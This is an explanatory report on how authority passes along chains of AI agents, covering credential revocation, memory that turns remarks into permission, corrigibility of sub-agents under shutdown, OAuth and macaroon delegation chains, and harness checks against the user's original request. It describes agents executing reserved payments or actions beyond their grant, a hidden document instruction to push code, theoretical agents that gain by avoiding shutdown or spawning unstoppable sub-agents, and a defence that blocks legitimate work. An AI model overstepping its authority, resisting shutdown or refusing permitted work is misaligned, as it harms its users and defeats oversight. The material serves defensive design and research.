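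### How long a withdrawn credential keeps working

Suppose the payments agent receives a credential at 10:00 that is valid for 60 minutes, and the officer withdraws permission at 10:05. If the bank's system checks only the expiry time, the agent can keep making payments for another 55 minutes. In general, if the officer withdraws permission after time t, a credential with lifetime L remains usable for L − t. If the withdrawal is equally likely at any moment during that lifetime, the average is L/2, or 30 minutes here.

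An hour is a realistic lifetime for an access token. Microsoft says that tokens for Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, typically last that long, and warns that the service could take up to an hour to react when an administrator deletes a user's account. An agent using a departed officer's account could keep its access for up to an hour after the account is deleted.

The simplest remedy is a short lease, a credential that expires quickly unless the agent renews it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers leases of about five minutes. If the agent's authority is withdrawn, its next renewal fails, so it can continue for at most five minutes. However, every agent must renew its lease twelve times an hour, with a short delay each time. The first version of *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, relies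 entirely on expiry, using tokens that last less than an hour, and leaves revocation for later.

Leases can add up along a delegation chain. If a sub-agent renews its lease from its manager just before the manager's lease runs out, it gains another five minutes, and its own sub-agent can do the same. Three levels could then continue for 15 minutes. To prevent this, the harness must end every lease no later than the one above it.

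Software can do a lot in five minutes. An agent that sends a payment every two seconds can send forty in 80 seconds. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore suggests limiting the number of operations instead of relying on time alone. A credential for ten payments allows at most ten wrong ones, however fast the agent works, though one of them could still be very large.

When a permission is withdrawn, checking each call with the service that holds the permissions limits the exposure to the action already in progress. Each check requires a network round trip. If that takes 50 milliseconds, the checks add only two seconds to forty payments, but they would noticeably slow an agent that reads thousands of files. The agent also depends on the permission service being available. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, the system with live checks refused operations when that service was unavailable.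 This is sensible for payments, but an outage also blocks work the officer has approved.

Microsoft reduces the number of checks by notifying services of important events. Services such as Exchange Online subscribe to these events and, according to Microsoft's documentation, can end a user's access in near real time when an administrator closes the account. According to an older Microsoft announcement, tokens in such sessions could then last 24 hours, since revocation no longer depended on expiry. However, every service needs a working connection to the source of the events, and a lost message would leave a long-lived token in use. Only some Microsoft 365 services have this feature. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses its use for software accounts, which matter more for agents than personal accounts do.

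A stop order passed down the tree halts the agents but doesn't revoke their credentials, and revocation is difficult when services can verify those credentials offline. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in that case "largely unsolved", because withdrawing the main agent's access has no clear, immediate effect on credentials further down. The token proposal above can revoke any branch of the tree, but revocation takes longer in deeper trees.

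*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon that keeps a ledger of which agent started which. When the harness retires an agent, it also retires every agent below that one, starting with the deepest, and deletes their grants so that nothing can run under those identities again. Starting with the deepest presumably ensures that no sub-agent is left without a manager, even briefly. Because the harness holds the ledger, it doesn't need a working manager to relay the command. The paper's main formal proofs concern limits on authority when an agent starts, not the retirement of a whole branch. The harness also can't undo anything that has already left the machine, such as a payment.

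A simple tree is inadequate when a sub-agent has more than one manager. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works for both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If the billing agent loses its authority, stopping the shared agent would interrupt legitimate scheduling, but leaving it running could let it keep its power over bills.

| Method | Further use after withdrawal | Main cost |
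|---|---|---|
| 60-minute credential | Up to 60 minutes | One renewal an hour |
| 5-minute leases | Up to 5 minutes, or more in a chain without a common end time | Twelve renewals an hour for each agent |
| Limit of ten uses | Up to ten actions | A new grant after every ten |
| Check at each call | The action in progress | A network trip per call, and no work during an outage |
| Stop order down the tree | Until the order reaches the deepest agent | A complete record of all agents, and a delay that grows with depth |

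For the officer's payments, a check at each call is the obvious choice, since there are only forty and mistakes are expensive. Short leases would do for reading invoices. Stop orders are still useful, because an orphaned sub-agent without a valid credential can still use up tokens.

### How memory turns remarks into standing permission

Many agents keep notes between sessions. A model condenses each session into short facts and rules, and later sessions start from those. Permission can outlive its source in these notes too, and the notes can even include permission that nobody gave.

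In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe one form of this problem, which they call "authority collapse". An agent's memory keeps a claim but drops the information about its source that limits how the agent may use it. For example, a supplier might write, "You normally pay us without a purchase order." If the agent's memory records "Pay this supplier without a purchase order", a later session can't tell that this came from the supplier and not the officer.

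Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise its later use, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven models, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from widely used memory systems. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also cite this result in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

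That count includes any combination with at least one collapse, so it shows little about how often collapses occurred. On average, the memories gave 17.8% of the unauthorised claims more authority than they had. They omitted another 74%, which lowered the rate. About two thirds of the claims that entered memory gained authority. The one combination without a collapse had saved none of the claims.

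The experimenters then gave models a memory without its source and a task that depended on it. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49.4% where the user had, so they effectively could not tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the text of the memory reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Storing a separate authority label with each memory reduced them to 5.8%, and using both the label and the source reduced them to 2.7%. Authorised actions rose slightly, to 53.9%.

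Those labels were correct by design. In a test of the whole process, a model predicted the labels instead, and unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while authorised actions went from 139 to 140. This is strong evidence for labels, although Zhan and colleagues had selected the models that did best in earlier trials. When every model had correct labels but no mention of the source, GPT-5.4 mini still took a third of the unauthorised actions.

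A label that records who said something doesn't record whether the statement still holds. If the officer said in March "pay this supplier without asking", the label will still be accurate in August, even if the officer withdrew the permission in May.

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested how models handle permissions that change. One model kept a memory of a company's history, in which managers granted, narrowed and withdrew permissions. Another model then acted from the memory alone. In one example, a buyer could order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and a later amendment allowed only lunches. A purchasing record then listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model treated this record as permission, and the second ordered refreshments.

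When the first model read the whole history at once, about 1% of actions were unauthorised. When it updated its memory step by step, the rate rose to 14.9% with free-text notes and 27.7% with structured records. When a structured record wrongly showed a permission, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials, compared with one of 390 trials after the record was corrected. Because the acting model was following its memory, a more careful one would hardly have helped.

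Old permissions could take effect again after people mentioned them. In one set of purchasing histories, the memory wrongly allowed 0.5% of unauthorised requests if nobody mentioned a superseded permission again, but 17.5% if the history contained two later mentions. In the cybersecurity tasks, withdrawn permissions more often stayed active because an update failed to save. When the experimenters fed agents' own logs back into the memory, the models created 171 permission records based only on those logs, compared with 4 in a control test. An agent that logs "paid invoice 12" might therefore later read the entry as permission to pay.

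Keeping only the permissions that came from authorised people reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. When the memory was rebuilt from the full history after every three updates, unauthorised actions fell to 4.3% and legitimate ones rose slightly, though the model that writes the memory used up to three times the input tokens. But the improvement doesn't last. In one purchasing test, unauthorised actions were 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading remarks, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

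Shah and Kathrotia would move this information out of the model's notes. In their design, the harness records each approval with its identifier and use count, along with any lease and any revoked memory entries. It keeps the record where the agent can't change it. They also cite a study by Zhang and Yang in which text deleted from a conversation could still affect the model's decisions. The server had kept some of its stored computation for the deleted steps, and this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the stored computation corrected all 25.

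### Shutdown that carries over to sub-agents

The problem of sub-agents that survive a shutdown is older than language-model agents. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or turn it off. One of their requirements is that the system preserve its programmers' ability to do so "even as the system creates new subsystems or self-modifies". A corrigible agent may therefore create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

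Their concern was incentives. They modelled an agent that maximises a score, or utility, U:

U = U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button

U = U_S if somebody presses it

U_N measures success at the normal task, and U_S rewards shutting down. The agent gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button if U_S is too low, and by getting someone to press it if U_S is too high. Balancing U_N and U_S can remove both incentives in simple cases. But an agent that obeys its own button might still build a helper that has none, so Soares and colleagues separately required U to favour creating sub-agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. They knew of no solution that met all five of their conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later proved that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five across a broad class of problems.

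Other formal work models sub-agents. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that makes cars can build a second assembly line run by a sub-agent that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it, at the same cost. One design for the main agent discourages it from building the unstoppable version but gives it a weak incentive to lobby. The sub-agent responds one step after the signal, so if each agent in a chain relayed the order, the delay would grow by one step per level. *Human Control* (2023) shows that agents designed by a method called causal indifference don't create incorrigible sub-agents. The guarantee that these agents can be shut down safely depends on further assumptions, including that a fully obedient course of action exists.

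*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a goal as recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The construction subtracts a penalty from the value of certain actions:

adjusted value = Q(s, a) − δ if action a creates an agent that isn't recursively corrigible

adjusted value = Q(s, a) otherwise

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s under the original goal. Because δ is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of Q, even the most useful forbidden action scores below the least useful permitted one. The paper proves that a goal built this way, with a small bonus for accepting corrections, is recursively corrigible and loses no performance by its adjusted measure as long as nobody requests a correction.

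The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents, and the paper leaves its full definition to others. For a language-model manager, part of the list is easy to write, because starting a sub-agent is a tool call that the harness can recognise. It is harder to classify a script that schedules a job for next week or an e-mail that sets another company's agent to work.

Few experiments have tested this requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves the preservation of safety measures outside its scope. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) says that its proposed test would need agents that create successors and can be shut down, but its worked model contains no shutdown action.

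The theory mostly concerns agents that would gain by avoiding shutdown. The orphaned payments agent has no such incentive and continues only because no stop order reached it. A harness that records every sub-agent it starts, and can stop them all without the manager's help, would solve this problem whatever the model's incentives. It could not stop an agent at another company that the manager had enlisted by email.

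## Credentials that record who delegated what to whom

A bank's payment system has no access to the harness that started an agent. It receives a payment order and a credential, and often the credential shows only that someone issued it. A credential can also record the original principal, each agent that received authority in turn, the scope at each hop (what that agent may do) and an expiry. The payment system could then check the officer's grant even if every brief along the way had misstated it.

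Suppose the manager passes ten of the forty payments to a payments agent, which starts a helper for invoice 17. The credential would contain this chain:

```
principal   finance officer
hop 1       manager           pay invoices 1-40     until 17:00
hop 2       payments agent    pay invoices 11-20    until 12:00
hop 3       helper            pay invoice 17        until 10:30
```

Authority shrinks at each hop, which engineers call attenuation. If Sᵢ is the set of actions granted at hop i, the agent at hop k may do only what every grant so far allows:

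Aₖ = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ

An intersection is never larger than any of the sets it combines, so no agent in the chain can have more authority than the one before it. How reliably a real system enforces this depends on how it builds the credential.

### OAuth token exchange

OAuth is the standard that lets an application use someone's account at another service, such as a calendar, without the person's password. The application receives an access token, a credential unrelated to the tokens that measure text. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one access token for another to call a further service on the user's behalf. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the service can't tell the program from the user, from delegation, in which the program keeps its own identity and the token names both.

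In the invoice case, the exchange would work like this:

1. The officer signs in. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, gives the manager a token with the officer as its subject and the manager as its current actor.
2. The manager passes this token to the payments agent. The payments agent sends it to the server with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token that the bank will accept for invoices 11 to 20.
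3. The server checks both identities and its own policy, then issues a new token. The officer is still the subject. The payments agent is now the current actor, and the manager moves one level down.
4. The helper does the same with the payments agent's token.

The helper's token would then contain the following, with the expiry in readable form:

```
{
  "sub":   "officer",
  "aud":   "bank payment system",
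  "scope": "pay:invoice-17",
  "exp":   "10:30",
  "act": { "sub": "helper",
           "act": { "sub": "payments-agent",
                    "act": { "sub": "manager" } } }
}
```

Suppose the helper asks for a token that covers all forty invoices. A carefully configured server would compare the request with the helper's existing token, which covers only invoice 17, and refuse. But Jones and colleagues don't require that comparison. They suggest limiting scope and lifetime to prevent abuse, and leave the policy to whoever runs the server. A server that checked only whether the officer may pay all forty invoices would issue the wider token.

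A token issued in exchange for another doesn't need a shorter lifetime either. In one of the specification's examples, the original token is valid for less than 27 minutes in total, and the new one lasts an hour. Revoking the original doesn't automatically revoke the new one.

The list of actors is also of limited use, because the bank must base its decision on the main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, add that the list omits the limits set at each hop, and that the server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. So the helper's token shows that the manager was involved, but not that the manager's authority covered invoice 17.

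### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a credential for cloud services whose mathematics prevents holders from widening the authority it grants, whatever the server's policy. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. Any holder can add caveats but cannot remove them.

The signature comes from a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short string. Computing it is easy with the key and practically impossible without it, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the key. In a macaroon, each signature becomes the key for the next one. If the payment system has a secret key K and issues the officer a macaroon with the identifier *id*, the three hops look like this:

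```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)                    the officer's macaroon
s1 = HMAC(s0, "invoice in 1-40")     officer -> manager
s2 = HMAC(s1, "invoice in 11-20")    manager -> payments agent
s3 = HMAC(s2, "invoice = 17")        payments agent -> helper
```

The helper receives the identifier, the three caveats and s3, but not the earlier signatures. To check a payment, the payment system uses K to recompute the chain from the identifier and the caveats, and compares the result with s3. It then tests the payment against every caveat.

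Suppose the helper tries to pay invoice 25. It could delete the last caveat, but the shorter list requires the signature s2, which the helper doesn't have. It can't change the caveat to "invoice = 25" either, because it would need s2 to compute the new signature. It can add a fourth caveat, "invoice in 1-40", and sign it correctly using s3, but the payment system requires all the caveats to hold, and invoice 25 still violates two of them.

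The helper also can't pay invoice 18, though the payments agent could. But nothing forces an agent to narrow the authority it passes on. If the payments agent had copied its own macaroon to the helper, the helper could have paid all ten invoices.

Macaroons can also enforce a condition like "send nothing until I approve". A third-party caveat makes the credential useless without proof from another service, in this case the one the officer uses to approve payments. The officer's software would add the caveat before the manager received the macaroon. It would create a new key and put two encrypted copies of it in the caveat, one for the payment system and one for the approval service, along with the condition that service must check.

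When the officer approves, the approval service uses that key to sign a second macaroon, and the agent presents both to the payment system. Until then, no agent in the chain can use the credential to pay, even if the officer's condition is missing from every brief and summary. The approval can expire within minutes or seconds, which limits the damage if the officer withdraws it.

Macaroons have their own drawbacks. The format has no field for agents' names, so the caveats show each restriction but not who added it, unless the agents include that information. Anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it within its caveats. Only the payment system can verify it, because verification requires K, and anyone with K could also create an unrestricted macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this last problem. Macaroons also lacked a formal standard, which was the first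 reason Madden (2024) listed for not using them.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the agents | Every actor, if the server records them | Only if a caveat includes them |
| Limits from earlier hops | Not recorded separately | All kept as caveats |
| Contact with the issuer at each hop | Required | Not needed |
| What prevents widening | The server's policy | The chain of keyed hashes |

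### Proposals for AI agents

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, adapt OAuth and OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that identifies users. They call delegation authenticated if outsiders can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs. The officer would sign in with an identity provider, register the agent there, and issue a delegation token that links the officer's identity to the agent's.

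This would let the bank rely less on apparent authority. If the officer limited the agent to preparing payments, the bank could see that limit in the token and would have no reason to assume that the agent could also send them.

Someone still has to turn the officer's sentence into a rule that software can enforce. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too unreliable on their own. In a later version, *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025), they propose that a language model translate the user's instructions into structured rules about resources such as folders and databases, and that the user then review those rules. For example, a user might allow access to everything about one project except its financial folders.

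The translation is another restatement, so it can lose a limit just as a brief can. But it happens before the agents start work, and the person who set the limit sees the result, which are considerable advantages over a brief. South and colleagues acknowledge that translations may be unreliable. They also expect repeated sign-ins to be a nuisance and worry about how much personal information the identity providers would hold.

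*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension, deals more directly with long chains. Services would have to validate the entire chain, and each delegation would have to reduce the scope, so that no agent could pass on more authority than it had.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once the server has issued it, while the circumstances of a delegation can change. They store each delegation as a link in a graph, which an authorization service consults whenever an agent requests access. Their model distinguishes six types of delegation, which can be combined:

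| Type | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do whatever the delegator may | The manager can do anything the officer can |
| Scoped | Only some actions or resources | Invoices 11 to 20 |
| Conditional | Valid only while a condition holds | Only from the company's network |
| Depth-bounded | At most K further hops | With K = 1, the manager can delegate to the payments agent, which cannot start a helper |
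| Temporal | Valid for a limited time | Until 17:00 |
| Group | Several principals must approve | The officer and the treasurer |

The officer's instruction would be a conditional delegation, valid only after approval.

For each resource, the service works out two sets of agents. One contains the agents with an active session in the resource's scope, for example the web department's projects. The other contains every agent that a chain of valid delegations connects to a person who may use the resource. Only agents in both sets get access:

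permitted agents = agents in scope ∩ agents with a chain from a permitted person

In Ibrahim and Li's example, a developer, Alice, delegates to a planning agent, which assigns one agent to read documents and another to change code. A design document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to the live system. The instruction may mislead the reading agent into trying this, but the service refuses because nobody has delegated code access to that agent.

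They prove that the service admits an agent only if a person has the relevant permission, an unbroken chain of delegation runs from that person to the agent, and there is an active session in a suitable scope. If someone removes a link and no other chain exists, the next check fails. The proof doesn't guarantee that authority narrows at every hop, since each application has to define which scopes count as narrower.

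The added delay seems acceptable. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, roughly 30% longer than without the agent rules. The mean more than doubled because some checks were much slower. The larger practical limit is that all requests must go through a service that everyone involved trusts, which is realistic within one company but much less so for a delegation chain that crosses several.

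### How far practice has come

Most organisations are far from using such credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% used shared keys for them. If the manager, the payments agent and the helper all use one key, the bank can't even tell which of them sent a payment.

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that no deployed protocol could cryptographically prove which person had authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth hop. This is partly because no widely used credential carries a verifiable chain of delegation, and partly because services have no common vocabulary for scopes. If one company's system grants "settle batch B" and another's grants "pay invoices 11–20", software can't determine which is narrower.

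The claim still appeared to hold at the end of August. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reported that no standard profile provided, at every hop, a credential that was narrower than the last, tied to the receiving agent, short-lived, and checked by software outside the model. Of the four common agent frameworks they examined, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in way to confine an agent's authority by default. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. It did better because it ties short-lived tokens to a particular server, but it did not narrow authority between agents or record who had delegated to whom.

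Dantuluri and Sundi then combined existing techniques in a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues a new credential for each delegation and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad credential. This largely follows from the design, since the broker permits only delegated actions. Both authors also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The timing result is more informative, because each check took only about 2.6 microseconds, too little to justify leaving it out. The broker could not stop an attacker who had stolen a credential and could also present the identity it was tied to.

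The April claim is about protocols that different organisations can share. A company that controls the issuer, the agents and the payment system could already enforce a three-hop chain with macaroons, provided it also recorded the agents' identities. The difficulty is getting other companies' systems to understand and trust those credentials.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth specifications, received several proposals in 2026 for recording delegation in credentials. Liu and colleagues would add a `delegation_chain` field to the token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to preserve and validate the list of actors. The IETF draft *Agent Delegation Chain* links each grant cryptographically to its parent, so that a service can check offline that no grant has a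 broader scope or later expiry than its parent. In an IETF draft on delegated authorization, each client signs another credential for the next client, and the service checks the restrictions at every step. Kumar (2026) combines narrowing of authority at each exchange with a person's authenticated consent.

These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which the IETF has not endorsed. Liu and colleagues' draft expires on 8 December 2026. The number of proposals shows that engineers recognise the gap, but because the proposals overlap, companies could end up building incompatible systems.

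The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has focused on the link between a user and an agent. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the foundation's proposed "on-behalf-of" method uses token exchange to name the user and the agent separately. Another method sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent waits. This would suit an officer who approves one batch of payments, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with large numbers of autonomous agents.

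The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has announced a summary of the comments and is still inviting feedback.

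The published evidence therefore supports the April claim through August 2026. The claim could become outdated quickly because so many drafts are in circulation, although banks and other services would still need to adopt a published standard.

### What a valid chain proves

A complete chain of credentials would prove that the officer granted authority over the forty payments, that part of it passed from the manager to the payments agent and then to the helper, and that a payment is within the limits set at each delegation. A manager could no longer create authority by writing "the officer has approved" in a brief.

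Such credentials would probably have prevented many of the failures in earlier experiments. In MasDrift, agents had the tools for the reserved actions. If their credentials had excluded those actions, the services behind the tools would have refused to perform them, regardless of what the briefs left out.

But a valid chain shows only that someone granted the use of a tool, not that the officer intended this payment. Suppose invoice 14 contains a fraudulent account number. The officer's grant covers invoice 14 and every signature is correct, so the payment system sends the money. A caveat with the genuine account number would stop the payment, but whoever wrote it would have to know that number.

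Mistakes at the first hop are just as hard to detect. If the officer's request to prepare payments becomes a grant to send them, the payment will be unauthorised even if every later hop narrows that grant correctly. Otsuka and colleagues similarly note that an agent under an attacker's control still has valid credentials and passes every cryptographic check, although it no longer follows its principal's instructions. A narrow scope limits what such an agent can do, but doesn't prevent misuse within that scope.

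More detailed scopes would help with some of these problems, though a scope that is too narrow also blocks work the officer wants done. They would help less where the request is unclear. The user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" may well have had the right to delete the shared ones, and the agent could have held a valid credential for doing so. To judge whether the user wanted those branches deleted, a reviewer needs the user's request, which the credential doesn't contain.

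## Checking each action against the original request

A harness can keep the officer's own words outside the delegation chain and compare every consequential action with them. Macaroons and token exchange record what one agent passed to the next, but this check relies on the original request instead, so it can still work when every manager has restated the request badly.

A prompt can only influence a model, so the check has to sit between the agent and its tools. Surapani and colleagues argue that separate software must examine every call before it takes effect, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. The model's own caution still helps by reducing the number of calls the software has to stop.

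### Source and Chain

Xu and colleagues compared a check of this kind with one that carries authority down the chain, using MasDrift, their benchmark of office tasks in which the user reserves some actions. Both checks begin with a policy that has one rule for each tool. A separate model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' names and descriptions. Each rule has a scope, which covers the permitted objects, content and recipients, and a stage, which is "now", "after approval" or "never". For the vendor-payment task, the policy included these rules:

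| Tool | Scope | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the payment queue | This week's pending payments | Now |
| Draft the payment batch | Validated payments, with anomalies flagged | Now |
| Issue a payment | Payments in the prepared batch | After approval |
| Post to the ledger | Payments approved and issued | After approval |
| Search the policy manual | Outside the task | Never |

The last rule is stricter than most users would want, since looking up the company's own policy seems harmless.

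When an agent calls a tool, the check assigns the call one level for scope and one for stage:

| Level | Does the call fit the scope? | Stage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Now | Allow |
| 1 | Unclear | After approval | Ask the user |
| 2 | No | Never | Deny |

The stricter level decides:

verdict = max(scope level, stage level)

The two defences apply this formula to different policies. "Source" always uses the original policy, which the harness stores where no agent can restate it. "Chain" gives each agent its own copy, and at each handoff a model can narrow that copy to suit the sub-task:

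new scope = old scope AND any added restrictions

new stage = max(old stage, proposed stage)

Ordinary code enforces both lines, so no handoff can widen the authority.

Suppose a worker two handoffs below the user receives the brief "complete the payment batch" and tries to pay invoice 12, which is in the batch. Under Source, the call fits the scope (level 0), but the payment tool's stage is "after approval" (level 1). The higher of the two levels is 1, so the harness requests the officer's approval, even though the brief doesn't mention approval. Once the officer approves the batch, the payment goes through. If the invoice were outside the batch, the scope level would be 2 and the harness would refuse the call.

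Under Chain, the verdict depends on whether either of the two handoffs changed the rule. If neither did, the harness asks the officer, as under Source. But the first handoff may have described the sub-task as "check the invoices and prepare the batch", and the model may have set the payment tool to "never" because preparing a batch doesn't involve paying. The stage level is then 2, and the harness refuses the payment even after the officer approves it. If the second handoff covers only comparing invoices with purchase orders, the model may also disable the drafting tool, so the worker can't draft the batch the officer asked for.

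### What the two defences cost

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which agents executed a reserved action and the percentage in which they finished every required step. The figures are averages over all eight multi-agent arrangements, including peer networks.

| Agents | Reserved action: no defence | Source | Chain | Task finished: no defence | Source | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
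| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Sol managing Nano | 12.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 89.7 | 57.9 |

Source reduced reserved actions in all six configurations and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. Chain practically eliminated reserved actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls that agents attempted, while Source blocked at most 3.5%. With Sol managing Nano, Chain lowered completion by 36.3 points. Chain added 16 to 42% to the agents' own token use, compared with 7 to 19% for Source.

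Xu and colleagues explain Chain's losses by what the delegating side can know. The model that narrows a policy sees the inherited policy, the sub-task, the next agent's role and the list of tools. It doesn't see the user's request, and it has to guess which tools agents further down will need. Its mistakes can only go in one direction, because the code rejects any widening, and nobody below can correct them. If each handoff wrongly disabled a given tool with probability d, independently of the others, a task that needs n tools would still have all of them after k handoffs with probability

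(1 − d)ᵏⁿ

With an invented d of 5%, three handoffs and four tools, that is 0.95¹², or 54%.

If no handoff narrowed anything, every agent would hold the original policy and Chain would give the same verdicts as Source. The experiment is therefore evidence against letting a model narrow authority at every handoff, but not against credentials that carry the officer's own limits unchanged, or credentials that code narrows along a clear line, such as a range of invoice numbers.

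Some of the drop in reserved actions with Source may come from better-informed agents rather than from the check itself. In the defended runs, the experimenters added a policy text to the agents' prompts, which works as a reminder, much like pinning. The share of all-Sol runs that lost the user's constraint fell from 44.7% to 1.1% with Source.

How well Source works in practice depends heavily on how the user answers requests for confirmation. No user was present in these tests, so the harness approved every request automatically, and most of the reserved actions that remained under Source followed such an approval. Xu and colleagues then rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every time. Reserved actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or fewer in every configuration. Completion fell by at most a further 1.1 points in five configurations and by 5.8 points for Sol, whose confirmations more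 often concerned required steps. These losses are probably overestimates, because the agents had no chance to look for another way after a refusal.

### How seldom people refuse

People are poor at checking actions, at least when permission prompts come one after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who did programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A second model that reviewed the same commands blocked 937 of them (89%).

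Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so real users may be more careful. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people pay more attention to a proposal they can judge as a whole.

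In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Engineers call this approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A check that sends a person 500 actions a day may then be less safe than one that sends five, because routine questions leave less attention for the dangerous one. Source does well by this standard, having asked for confirmation on 1.1 to 2.7% of tool calls. At that rate, a run of 69 calls, the average for a three-level hierarchy, would produce one or two questions, while a prompt for each of the officer's payments would produce forty.

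Asking users to approve fewer actions doesn't guarantee that they make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on all 18 actions approved 40% of these seven. In another group, a model handled the routine actions and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far, and the participants approved 46% of the seven.

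A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Their rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided everything case by case. Yan assigned some of the group's members without randomisation, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result doesn't support the hope that users will settle such questions beforehand.

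Checking an action on its own can miss a violation of the original request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to object. The problem is how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

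They showed 80 volunteers a mix of safe and unsafe requests in four formats:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Its exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

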